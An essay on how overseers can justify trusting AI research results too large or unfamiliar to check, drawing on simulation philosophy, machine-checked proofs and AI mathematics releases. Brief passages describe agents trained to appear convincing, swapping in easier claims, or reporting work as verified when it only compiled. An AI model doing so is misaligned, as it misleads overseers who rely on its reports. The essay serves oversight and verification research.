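# Trusting AI-produced research results that humans cannot fully check

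## What makes a research result impossible to check in full

Checking a research result in full means following every step from the starting assumptions to the conclusion and finding each one sound. A patient reader can do this for a short proof or a small calculation. Scientists who work with large computer simulations have long relied on results that no one can follow from beginning to end, and AI systems now put other researchers in a similar position. These systems write proofs, run experiments and draw conclusions faster than people can read them, and people could not follow some of this work even with unlimited time. Someone must still decide whether to rely on it, such as a journal editor, an engineer, a regulator or the safety team of an AI company. We call that person or group the overseer.

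### Computer simulations

Under the narrow definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013), a computer simulation is a program that approximates, in small steps, how a mathematical model behaves. For example, a cup of coffee might start 80 degrees warmer than the room and lose heat at a rate of 10 percent of the remaining difference per minute. The equation for this has an exact solution, which puts the coffee 29.4 degrees above room temperature after ten minutes. A simulation with one-minute steps instead multiplies the difference by 0.9 ten times and gets 27.9 degrees. With half-minute steps, it multiplies by 0.95 twenty times and gets 28.7. Shorter steps bring the answer closer to the exact solution, but halving the step length doubles the number of steps, and the result is still an approximation.

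A computation can be too long for a person to check in full even when each step is easy to follow. A weather model that tracks ten quantities in each of a million cells of air over a hundred thousand time steps makes a trillion updates. A person who checked one update every second without sleeping would need more than 31,000 years.

A simulation's output depends on much besides the physics, so understanding the physics is not enough to check it in full. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists approximations, coding tricks, hardware and laborious calibration against data. Some processes, such as clouds, are too small or too complex for a climate model to represent directly, so modellers substitute a simpler formula whose settings cannot be fixed by theory alone. Even the choice of programming language or compiler can change the numbers. Observations cannot always confirm the result either,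 because scientists often use simulations where data are sparse or an experiment is not feasible. Philosophers use the term "opacity" for the degree to which people cannot know or understand why a method gave the result it did.

### Research agents and the October 2026 manuscripts

A research agent is an AI system that carries out research steps and chooses what to do next, whereas a simulation applies the rules its programmers wrote. Given an open problem, the agent picks an approach, tries it, continues or abandons it, and writes up what it found.

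In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results from one of its internal models. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, people worked with the model to turn the arguments into manuscripts, and the model then wrote each argument in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Experts in the relevant fields can manage ten papers, each with a machine-checked proof. But on 6 October the company published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems.

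OpenAI's mathematical results took little human effort to produce. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reported that most of them came from a single prompt to a single agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) put the cost, very roughly, at between 100 and 1,000 dollars per result. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, and the model produced something publishable on 372 of them, or around 9 percent. By the company's own account, it fully solved 63 percent of those 372 and settled special cases of another 27 percent.

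The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which broke the argument of one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. Leech and colleagues report that by 10 October another 14 papers had needed repairs, which they consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. Finding faults in only 17 of the 722 papers after four days is weak evidence that the rest are correct, because nobody had read more than a fraction of them.

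There are two figures for the share of manuscripts that a computer had already checked, and they count different things. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) uses the figure from OpenAI's repository, where about 42 percent of the top-line results have Lean formalisations. That is roughly 156 results if each of the 372 problems has one top-line result. The repository also includes a warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who are learning Lean, gives a figure of 45 percent of all 722 papers, or about 325, but this includes every paper that came with any Lean code at all. According to the post, about 38 of 290 theorems with Lean code have code that does not state the paper's main theorem, so it cannot prove it. The three withdrawn papers had no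 Lean code.

Neither percentage is the share of results that somebody has confirmed. Leech and colleagues treat the 42 percent as complete certificates of correctness, but add that nobody had yet compared the formal statements with the original problems. A month later, the mathematician who writes Xena expected these comparisons to turn out well, but found that people had still not made them for many of the papers.

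### Four obstacles to checking

The October manuscripts are hard to check mainly because there are so many of them, even if each is readable on its own. If a competent referee needs forty hours per paper, the 719 left after the withdrawals would take 28,760 hours, or about sixteen years of full-time work, and would need busy specialists in dozens of fields. Dependence between papers adds to the work, because a referee who accepts one may be accepting others unread. For example, the release includes a 62-page proof about Hilbert's tenth problem, here the question of whether any algorithm can tell if an equation has a solution in fractions. The proof relies on two other results from the release, and nobody had confirmed either when Leech and colleagues wrote.

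A single result can also be too long for anyone to read. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, used AI to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The theorem was first proved in the 1990s, but this formal proof is new and has 13 million lines. Reading it once, at ten seconds a line, would take about twenty working years. When Anthropic asked the mathematician behind Xena to look at the proof, his own computer ran out of memory. He declined to make any claim about it until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which the code compiled, meaning that the computer had checked the proof. Length can even make it hard to know what a proof proves. One Lean formulation of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of new code just to state the question.

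Extra time does not help a reader who lacks the concepts needed to understand a result. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Carlsmith imagines asking online crowdworkers to judge new research in string theory. Even if they had AI assistants to help, he finds it hard to see how they would succeed. Human experts may end up in the same position. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) expect that as research agents take over more of the work, their arguments will increasingly use concepts and structures that people do not know. The October papers give only weak support for this forecast, since the ones that mathematicians have discussed in most detail mostly extend known techniques. For example, the 199-page paper that excludes zeros of the Riemann zeta function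 from part of the region where they might lie describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

Finally, the fact in question may be impossible to observe. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of whether an advanced AI system will act against its developers' intentions once it is in use. The direct test would be to place the system where it could do serious harm and watch, which nobody can do safely. Researchers instead study proxies, measurable things that stand in for the property they care about. They test the system's honesty, measure its internal workings, or train small models to misbehave and study those. Even if every experiment is short, clearly written and free of error, and the overseer has read them all, the overseer may still not know how the system will behave. Simulations of a future climate or the inside of a star have the same problem.

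These obstacles call for different remedies. More referees or random sampling would help with volume. A computer can check a long proof if it is written in a formal language. Unfamiliar concepts require readers to learn them or find an interpreter they can trust. No amount of reading can settle a claim about an unobservable fact, because the doubt is about whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Automated alignment research, in which AI systems study how to make AI systems behave as intended, is the most likely to face all four obstacles at once.

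### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Checking a result also requires some agreement on what counts as a correct answer. Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy, building on a distinction by the AI researcher Jan Leike. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear success criteria, and experts reliably agree on whether a result meets them. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a paper's findings imply, lacks such criteria, and competent experts may disagree about the result.

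Whether a task is crisp does not determine how easy it is to check. The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is crisp, but no human can read it. Bowkis and colleagues point out that people can tell at a glance whether a photograph contains a bus, although nobody can write down exactly what makes the answer right. That task is fuzzy but easy to supervise. Fuzzy tasks become hard to supervise when human judgement is systematically wrong, because additional reviewers then repeat the first one's mistake. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists believed light must travel through. Most physicists accepted it on poor evidence until the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led them to give it up.

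Carlsmith similarly divides research into three kinds. In "number-go-up" work, the evaluator checks only whether a metric improved. In normal science, in which he includes mathematics, evaluators can rely on experiments and proofs. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they can do little except think about the question, and he thinks humanity has a much weaker record of reaching agreement there. These kinds overlap in practice, because even work with a clear measure of success involves many small judgment calls. An agent that automatically probes another AI system for bad behaviour produces a count of failures, but to get that count, it has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test situations and how to interpret ambiguous responses. The October manuscripts involve such judgments too, since mathematicians can agree that a proof is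 valid and still disagree about whether the special case it covers is real progress on the problem.

### Judging the output and judging the process

An overseer who cannot inspect a result can still examine how it was produced. Carlsmith distinguishes evaluation that focuses on an output, such as a paper or a proof, from evaluation that focuses on the process behind it, such as the AI system and how its developers trained it. A referee who checks a proof line by line is evaluating an output. A hospital that accepts a laboratory's blood results without repeating the tests is evaluating a process, because it relies on what it knows about the laboratory's methods, staff and record. Most real evaluation combines the two, and Carlsmith expects the same for AI research. For example, referees read a surprising proof more charitably if it comes from a respected mathematician than if it comes from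 a stranger, and they are probably right to do so.

For research agents, judging the process mostly means extrapolating. The overseer studies how a system behaves on tasks where good checks exist, perhaps looks inside it for signs of how it reaches its answers, and infers how far to trust it on tasks where the checks are weak. This inference is reliable only to the extent that the two sets of tasks are similar. It also requires information that outsiders may not have. Anybody with a large enough computer can use Lean code to check some of the October results themselves, but OpenAI disclosed much less about the process that produced them. Leech and colleagues found prompts for only ten of the proofs, along with compressed summaries of how the model had attempted those ten problems. The figure of 4,000 attempted problems is useful evidence about the process because it shows how often the model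 produced nothing to publish, but it does not show how often the published results were wrong.

For decades, people who use simulations have had to justify relying on results they cannot follow, and they have working methods for doing so. They run a program on problems whose answers they already know, compare models built by separate teams, and vary the assumptions to see whether the conclusion changes. They developed these methods for programs that apply fixed rules and are not trained to win approval. A research agent chooses its own steps, and, as Bowkis and colleagues stress, training on human feedback pushes its work towards whatever looks correct to human judges. Methods that expose errors in a weather model may therefore miss errors in a system whose training has rewarded it for being convincing.

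## When belief is justified without following the reasoning

An engineer who relies on a simulation without following its computation may have good reason to, or may simply be lucky if the result is right. Philosophers of science have tried to explain the difference. They started by defining opacity more precisely, because what an overseer needs in place of full understanding depends on what the overseer doesn't understand.

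### Two definitions of opacity

Most later writers start from the definition of epistemic opacity in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys 2009). A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process", roughly those that bear on whether its result deserves belief. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. A short proof is opaque to a student who has not read it yet, but not essentially opaque, because the student could work through it in an afternoon. Humphreys held that most computational science is essentially opaque to humans, because its computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand in practice.

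Symons and Horner (2014), in *Software Intensive Science*, show the scale of the problem by counting the paths through a program, where a path is one complete route through its instructions. Each two-way branch, such as "if the mass is below 10 units, skip to line 100", doubles the number of paths, so ten independent branches give 1,024 paths and a hundred give about 1.3 × 10^30. Symons and Horner estimate that software has about one such branch for every ten lines, so a program with a hundred branches is only about 1,000 lines long. Almost all modern scientific software has more than 50,000 lines. They estimate that testing the 1,000-line program at one path per second would take about ten trillion lifetimes of the universe. Testing a billion paths per second would still take 40 trillion years, and the testing program would also need to be tested.

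Symons and Horner put the longest program that anyone could test completely at about 300 lines. They round 2^30, which is about a billion, to a hundred million, but correcting this only lowers the limit to around 280 lines.

Knowing every step would still not be enough for full understanding. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows and has checked every relevant computation in a simulation. She may still be unable to say which earlier steps were responsible for the result, or how it would have changed if one of them had been different. For example, one climate model predicted that sea level would rise by 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. Someone who understood why could say roughly how the figure would change if the model treated clouds differently, or what would have to change to make it 0.32 metres. Climate scientists usually have to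 run the model again to find out.

Beisbart therefore defines opacity as a method's disposition to resist knowledge and understanding. A method is opaque to the extent that average scientists who have set it up and applied it for the first time find it difficult to know and understand why the outcome arose. On this definition, opacity comes in degrees, and work can reduce it. The definition also explains what is unsatisfying about a formal proof of 13 million lines. The computer has checked every step, but the people who accept the proof are in much the same position as Susan, because the check does not show them why the theorem is true.

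### Is opacity only bad engineering?

Newman (2015), in *Epistemic Opacity, Confirmation Holism and Technical Debt*, denies that opacity follows from a program's size or the limits of human minds. Good programmers divide a large program into modules that affect each other only through defined connections, so nobody needs to test every path through the whole. If the hundred branches sit in ten modules of ten branches each, testing each module separately takes 10 × 1,024, or 10,240 tests. At one test per second, that takes less than three hours. The connections need some additional tests.

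According to Newman, simulations become opaque because their builders take shortcuts. They patch the program in ways that nobody fully understands, which later leads to errors and extra maintenance, a burden that software engineers call technical debt. In a companion paper, *Data Quality Implications of Scientific Software Complexity* (2015), Newman cites a study of a commercial system that went through six releases in 17 years. Defects that spanned several components took more than 20 times as many changes to correct as defects in a single component, and were six to eight times more likely to remain in the next release.

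In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) reply that good engineering also creates opacity. A well-made module hides its inner details so that other programmers can use it without thinking about them. Those programmers save effort by trusting whoever wrote and tested the module.

Newman's remedy works less well for research agents. Their neural networks have up to trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that training sets automatically. No programmer divided the network into modules, and better programming habits would not have made it readable. But an overseer can still ask the agent for well-structured work. A proof split into short lemmas, or an analysis split into parts that others can test separately, is easier to check however opaque the agent is.

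### Computational reliabilism

If people had to survey every step before they could reasonably believe a result, hardly anyone would be justified in believing a weather forecast. Durán and Formanek drop that requirement. They build on reliabilism, a theory that the philosopher Alvin Goldman developed, on which a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Goldman compares such a process to a good espresso machine. One good cup from an unknown machine may be luck, but if the machine is reliable, the next cup will probably be good too. Durán and Formanek call their version computational reliabilism, and its argument has four premises:

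1. Humans cannot access and survey all the steps of most computer simulations.
2. A person is justified in believing a result if a reliable process produced it, meaning one that yields true results most of the time.
3. People can show that a simulation is reliable from the outside, without inspecting each step.
4. The methods they use to show this must be reliable too, and anyone who relies on them should be able to give reasons for thinking so.

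It follows that a person with such reasons can be justified in believing the result of an opaque simulation.

A belief that is justified in the sense of the second premise can still be false. Suppose a research agent's papers are right 98 percent of the time. An overseer who accepts 719 of them is justified in believing each one, but should expect about 14 to be wrong. If a paper depends on two others from the same batch, and errors occur independently, the chance that all three are right falls to 94 percent. Whether that is good enough depends on what people do with the result. In *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, Smart, James and colleagues argue that when a decision to use a model needs moral justification, the model's reliability cannot provide it, and that people must put robust human procedures around the model's outputs.

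Durán and Formanek's fourth premise departs from Goldman, who requires only that a process be reliable, whether or not anyone can show it. They also require reasons to believe the process is reliable, because scientists do check the tests they rely on. This requirement creates a regress. A simulation that starts from random numbers is only as trustworthy as the program that generates them, which in turn needs its own evidence, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where the chain ends. Scientists usually stop at something that many people have used for many purposes, such as arithmetic or a common compiler. That is sensible, but few parts of a new AI system have been in use long enough to meet that standard.

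Critics have also attacked the third premise. Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, questions whether outside evidence can pass its credibility on to a result, and whether anyone can explain an artefact's reliability while ignoring its internal features. For example, the espresso machine's past cups are good evidence about the next one only while its parts stay the same, and someone who never looks inside may not notice a change.

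### Four sources of reliability

Durán and Formanek name four kinds of evidence that a simulation is reliable. They consider verification and validation stronger than expert knowledge alone, but they do not measure how much each kind of evidence contributes.

Verification checks that a program solves its equations correctly, and validation checks that the equations fit the world. A research agent as a whole has no equivalent of these equations, because nobody has specified exactly what good research is. Some of its products do have an exact specification, such as a formal proof or code with a defined task. These products can be checked against their specifications, and the checks remain valid when a developer replaces the agent because they apply to the product.

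In robustness analysis, scientists build several different models and check which results they share. Durán and Formanek give the example of two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one representing individual people and the other representing regional populations connected by travel. The simulations agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, although the regional model had it reaching a larger share of the population, by 5 to 10 percent. An overseer can easily give several research agents the same question, but if developers trained them on much the same text, their agreement may reflect shared mistakes.

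The third source is a history of successes and failures. Durán and Formanek include the history of techniques as well as of individual programs, since programmers keep the methods that worked and drop those that did not. Failures can teach as much as successes. Durán, in *Beyond transparency* (2026), recalls the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients overdoses. Its makers had not tested the software thoroughly, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup safety mechanism. Research agents have such a history, since their developers know a good deal about which training methods and tools tend to work. The developers know much less about any particular agent, because a new model usually replaces it within months.

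Expert knowledge is the weakest source of justification on its own, because experts can be idiosyncratic. Climate science relies on it unusually heavily because data for validation are scarce. Experts choose the assumptions that go into a simulation and judge whether the output falls within a plausible range. With a research agent, they have much less control over the assumptions, because the agent makes many of the choices itself. Judging plausibility is also harder when the aim is discovery, because an expert who distrusts every surprising result will reject some of the best ones, but accepting surprises removes a way of catching errors.

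Experts also have to judge what a good test score is evidence of. In 2016 two computer scientists, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals. It scored 0.95 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 percent, which suggested that the original score did not come from memorising the photographs. Durán argues that the score still gave no reason to believe that a person was a criminal, because criminality depends on laws and social circumstances, and a face does not reveal it. A research agent could make the same kind of mistake by drawing a conclusion that an accurate measurement does not support.

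### Which process is the reliable one?

One can describe the process that produced a result narrowly or broadly. The same theorem may count as the output of a particular AI model, of that model with a certain prompt, or of a whole pipeline that includes tools, filters and human editors. These processes can have very different success rates. Conee and Feldman press this objection against reliabilism in general in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*. Statisticians call a similar difficulty the reference-class problem.

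Suppose experts have checked 1,000 results from one agent. Of these, 900 were routine calculations, and 9 of them were wrong. The other 100 were arguments about unfamiliar questions, and 30 of them were wrong. The agent was right 96 percent of the time overall, but only 70 percent of the time on unfamiliar questions. If the next result concerns an unfamiliar question, 70 percent is clearly the better guide. A narrower class fits the new case better but contains less evidence. An overseer might narrow the class further, to unfamiliar questions posed with the current prompt, and find five results, all correct. But a process that fails 45 percent of the time would still get five in a row right about once in twenty tries.

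One statistical proposal, from the philosopher James Beebe, is to keep dividing the class until further divisions no longer change the success rate. Dutant and Olsson, in *Is there a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?*, prove that this either gives no definite answer or counts every true belief as reliably formed and every false one as unreliably formed. The second result is useless to someone who does not yet know which beliefs are true. Olsson (2011), in *The Generality Problem Naturalized*, treats a major part of the problem as an empirical question about how often people agree in their judgements of reliability. People probably agree about thermometers and eyesight, which they have used all their lives, but they have had little time to develop shared habits of judging research agents.

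It is usually most useful for an overseer to assess the reliability of the whole pipeline, because the pipeline delivers the result. OpenAI's model failed on most of the problems it received before the October release, but the published papers could still be highly reliable if the company's filter removed the bad attempts.

The drawback of judging the pipeline is that a new model, prompt or filter makes it a different pipeline. Suppose that experts can fully check 20 results a month and the developer replaces the model after four months. If all 80 results are correct, the experts can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 3.7 percent. To get below 1 percent, they would need 299 correct results in a row, which would take 15 months. By then the model would have been out of use for 11 months. They could count some of the old record towards the new pipeline if the two were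 similar enough, but they would have to show that they were.

Durán tries to avoid relying on the record alone by treating reliability as a propensity, a tendency to give good results over an appropriate range of cases. This leaves the question of which range is appropriate. IBM promoted Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, based on its performance in the United States. Durán reports that in South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched the best judgement of local clinicians. Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, concede that computational reliabilism does not say how the four sources combine or for what range of cases a model is reliable. In their example, a neural network that replaced part of a climate model was accurate on its test data but failed once sea-surface temperatures rose more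 than 4 kelvin above those in its training data.

Buijsman and Durán contrast this with AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. According to one analysis they cite, it works so well because the library of known structures for single protein domains, the units from which larger proteins are built, is essentially complete. New proteins therefore rarely differ much from those the system was trained on. But people often want research agents to answer questions that nobody has answered, and the more original the question, the less anyone can infer from an agent's record on earlier ones.

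### Neither instrument nor expert

People rely on instruments such as thermometers, and on specialists, without following every step behind their results. Duede (2022) argues in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, fits neither category.

Scientists trust some instruments because a physical process connects them to the world. In a Geiger counter, radiation triggers an electrical charge whether or not the user knows any physics. Galileo could improve his telescopes without a theory of how their lenses worked. Scientists trust other instruments, including simulations, because they know the principles behind them and when those principles apply. A neural network has no direct physical connection to its subject. Its developers know how it multiplies and adds numbers, but not what general rules, if any, the trained network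 follows. A good track record is not enough by itself either, Duede argues, because networks that do equally well on test data can behave very differently in use.

A physicist may accept a theorem without being able to follow the proof, because the mathematician who proved it is respected and other mathematicians have reviewed it. Duede holds that this trust is justified only if at least one of the people being trusted has evaluated the proof. He argues that nobody can evaluate a neural network's reasons for an output, even if the network has any.

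This last argument is weaker against today's research agents than against the systems Duede had in mind, which mostly classified data or predicted quantities. An agent that writes a proof writes out its reasons. A mathematician can check them, or a computer can if the proof is formal, and then how the agent found them no longer matters. Duede accepts that opacity is harmless when people can verify the output independently. His objection still applies when the chain of trust ends with the agent, as it does for a paper that nobody has checked and for choices the paper doesn't report, such as which experiments the agent ran but left out.

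Duede thinks the reliability of deep learning needs a new kind of justification, but he does not conclude that scientists should stop relying on it. He sees a promising start in methods that experiment on the network. Researchers change the input and observe how the output responds, which lets them ask the what-if questions that Susan could not answer. An overseer can do something similar with a research agent by removing an assumption that a theorem needs and asking for a proof again. If the agent still delivers one, the overseer has reason to doubt its other proofs, even without reading them.

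## Verification and validation, tested on machine-checked proofs

Verification comes closer to certainty than any other evidence that can support an opaque result. It works best on mathematical proofs that a computer can check, so these proofs are a good place to see which questions it leaves unanswered.

### Solving the equations right and solving the right equations

Verification means checking whether a computation does what its specification says, and validation means checking whether the specification fits the part of the world, or the question, that the user cares about. Patrick Roache, whose textbook *Verification and Validation in Computational Science and Engineering* (1998) helped settle these terms, describes verification as solving the equations right and validation as solving the right equations.

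The exact solution to the cooling coffee equation puts the coffee 29.4 degrees above room temperature after ten minutes. A simulation with one-minute steps is off by 1.5 degrees, one with half-minute steps by 0.75, and one with quarter-minute steps by 0.37. In theory, halving the step size should roughly halve this method's error, so the pattern is good evidence that the code is right. Few useful equations have a known exact solution, so engineers often choose a solution first and then construct a problem that it solves.

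Suppose that after ten minutes a thermometer in a real cup of coffee reads 27.9 degrees above room temperature, while the simulation, run with very short steps, gives 29.4. The simulation is 1.5 degrees too warm because its equation leaves out the heat lost by evaporation, and shorter steps cannot correct that. It passes verification but fails validation for a user who needs the temperature to within a degree.

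The crude simulation with one-minute steps gives 27.9, the same as the thermometer reading, because its numerical error happens to cancel the error from leaving out evaporation. An engineer who only compared outputs with measurements would accept it, and would then find that a more accurate computation made the match worse. This is why engineers usually verify a program before they validate it.

### Can anyone verify a model of nature?

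In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994), Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz object to the words "verification" and "validation". Verifying a statement ordinarily means establishing that it is true, and they argue that nobody can do this for a model of a natural system. This mattered in practice because governments were using groundwater models to judge whether sites were safe for nuclear waste.

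Their argument depends on the difference between closed and open systems. A proof in logic or mathematics is closed, because everything that bears on the conclusion is in the premises, whereas a groundwater model is open. The model requires a value for how easily water passes through the rock, which geologists measure at a few boreholes and estimate everywhere else, using further assumptions about their instruments and about how small samples represent large volumes. If a prediction fails, any of these assumptions may be at fault. Even in a successful prediction, two errors may have cancelled out, as in the coffee cup, or a different model might have predicted the same thing. Successful predictions therefore confirm a model, in the sense of adding support, but never establish that it is true.

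Engineers can reply that they claim less than this. They treat validation as something that can be partial and is always relative to a use, so a model accurate to within two degrees may be enough for a given user. To that extent the dispute is about words, but the words matter when a regulator takes "validated" to mean "true". Oreskes and her coauthors also accept that the purely mathematical parts of a model can be verified, because those parts are closed.

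Eric Winsberg raises a different problem in *Science in the Age of Computer Simulation* (2010). He argues that for complex systems, scientists often cannot separate verification from validation. They cannot show that the program's output is close to the exact solution of their equations, and they have no independent grounds for the equations the program solves, because they have altered these to make the computation work. In simulations of explosions, for example, a real shock wave is far thinner than the grid cells, and a straightforward computation produces false ripples. Programmers therefore spread the shock over several cells by adding "artificial viscosity", a friction that is not in the physical theory. The main reason to accept it is that simulations with it give good results, but those results support the equations and the method of solving them only together.

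Beisbart replies in *Should Validation and Verification Be Separated Strictly?* (2019) that verification and validation remain different methods even where scientists cannot validate the equations separately. Checking the program against the equations it is supposed to solve is still worthwhile, because a later comparison with data then tests those equations and not an unknown mixture of equations and coding errors. Winsberg seems right about how modellers often justify their results, but as in the coffee cup example, a good match that comes from two cancelling errors gives no reason to expect a good match in the next case.

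### Claim, artefact and verdict

A formal proof is closed in the sense of Oreskes and her coauthors, so a computer can verify it in the strict sense. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes such a proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. The counterpart of validation is checking whether the formal statement is the one the author intended.

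Eigner and colleagues distinguish three things when checking a research result. The claim is what the author asserts, in words, formulas and tables. The artefact is what the computer runs, such as a formal theorem, a statistical script or a simulation. The verdict is the tool's output, such as "proof accepted" or "p < 0.05". A good tool gives a correct verdict on the artefact, but no tool guarantees that the artefact matches the claim. For example, if a script leaves out half of the patients, the verdict is still correct for the patients included, but it doesn't test a claim about all of them.

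The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a two-line example on his blog, Xena. By Fermat's Last Theorem, the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. A careless author might write in Lean that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. Lean accepts this statement as well-formed, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

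That mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement and the failure would lead the author to look for the cause. A mistake that makes the statement too weak is worse. If the author had added a stray condition that no number meets, such as that n is also below 3, the statement would be true only because it applied to no numbers, and Lean would accept a very short proof. Lecture notes from an MIT course (2026) use the term "specification risk" for any difference between the formal statement and what the mathematician meant. A successful proof rules out differences that make the statement false, but not those that make it too weak.

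An artefact can be faithful to a claim in two ways. Eigner and colleagues call it statement-faithful if it establishes the same conclusion about the same objects under the same assumptions, with every number the same. It is argument-faithful if it also follows the author's reasoning. Statement-faithfulness is enough for someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true, but checking whether the proof in a paper is correct also requires argument-faithfulness.

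### The fidelity audit

Eigner and colleagues propose a procedure called a fidelity audit for examining the gap between claim and artefact. It begins by freezing the claim in the author's own words and listing every reading of any ambiguous wording. From then on, ten acts require a human's approval, including replacing the claim with an easier one, adding an assumption without disclosing it, and reporting "verified" when the code has only compiled.

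The auditor, who may be another AI system, sees only the frozen claim, the source text and the finished artefacts, so that the builder's own reasoning does not count as evidence. The auditor extracts the claims from the source again and works out which artefact checks which claim. Mechanical checks then look for known traps, such as a marker that tells Lean to accept a step without proof. The auditor translates each artefact literally back into ordinary language, and changes one assumption or number at a time to see whether the check still passes when it should fail. After comparing the resulting map of claims and artefacts with the builder's map and logging every mismatch, the auditor proposes one of five verdicts for each claim:

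- Faithful: the audit found no difference between claim and artefact.
- Proof changed: the claim holds, but by a different argument from the author's.
- Statement changed: the artefact establishes something else.
- Undecided: nobody can yet tell, for example because the claim is ambiguous.
- Not proven: a faithful attempt failed.

A human makes the decisions at four points. Before anything runs, the human states the claims, the conditions for accepting them and any interpretation that matters. After the tools have run, the human reviews their interpretation of each claim. After the audit, the human decides whether to respond to each mismatch by trying again, accepting it with a label, openly changing the claim or giving up. At the end, the human accepts or rejects the verdicts and confirms the record of what the human and the AI each contributed.

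A trial run shows why the second point is needed. One claim was that the maximum of x·e⁻ˣ for x ≥ 0 is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/e, or about 0.3679. The system tested both possible readings in Lean, which refuted that the maximum is exactly 0.37 and proved that it rounds to 0.37, but only the author can say which one they meant.

The procedure is sensible, but there is little evidence yet of how well it works. Eigner and colleagues tried their tools on two short claims and did not run the audit on either. They have not measured how often the audit would find a real mismatch. In their version, one AI model writes the audit, the translations back into English and the artefacts for every tool, so it could make the same misreading in all of them.

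### The Riemann hypothesis, a proof without a paper

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. The function has "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. According to the hypothesis, all its other zeros lie on the line in the complex plane where the real part is 1/2.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. He published it only as Lean code, about 17 million lines in 175,187 files, with a four-page note. Citing the note, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge chose not to publish a prose version, which ran past 250,000 pages, and that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

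The people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expresses "full confidence" in the proof and answers four questions that Buzzard had published eight days before it appeared.

**Is the formal statement the right one?** The proof uses a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that was already in Mathlib, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted it to suit their proof. A contributor had added one to an earlier version of Mathlib "just for fun", and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the later work on it. The statement is also short enough to read. In words, if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The statement excludes 1 because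 the zeta function has no value there, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere.

The statement still depends on Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. Contributors have checked this definition by proving in Lean that the function equals the usual series 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … wherever the real part of s exceeds 1, and that it is complex-differentiable everywhere except at s = 1. By a standard theorem, only one function has both properties.

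Other statements are much harder to validate. The company Axiom has announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry. According to Xena, understanding the statement requires around 5,600 lines of definitions, most of them in a library that AI wrote. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the most unusual groups carefully, and thought that by far the best evidence that the statement was correct was that Axiom's code proves it. The proof is evidence because most random errors in a list of groups would make the classification false, but it would not catch an error that made the statement too weak. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) warn in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that a rush to formalise everything is likely to do lasting damage if people do it poorly.

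Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's library without errors and obtained the same exported proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists the export at about 62 gigabytes.

**Does the code prove that statement?** A library can redefine a familiar name, and no reader would notice the change in 17 million lines. Volunteers therefore wrote a separate file that contains the statement and imports only Mathlib. Two independent programs compared this statement with the theorem that Alpöge's library proves, and the two matched. Sutherland also confirmed that the Mathlib files in the build were identical to the official ones and that the proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms.

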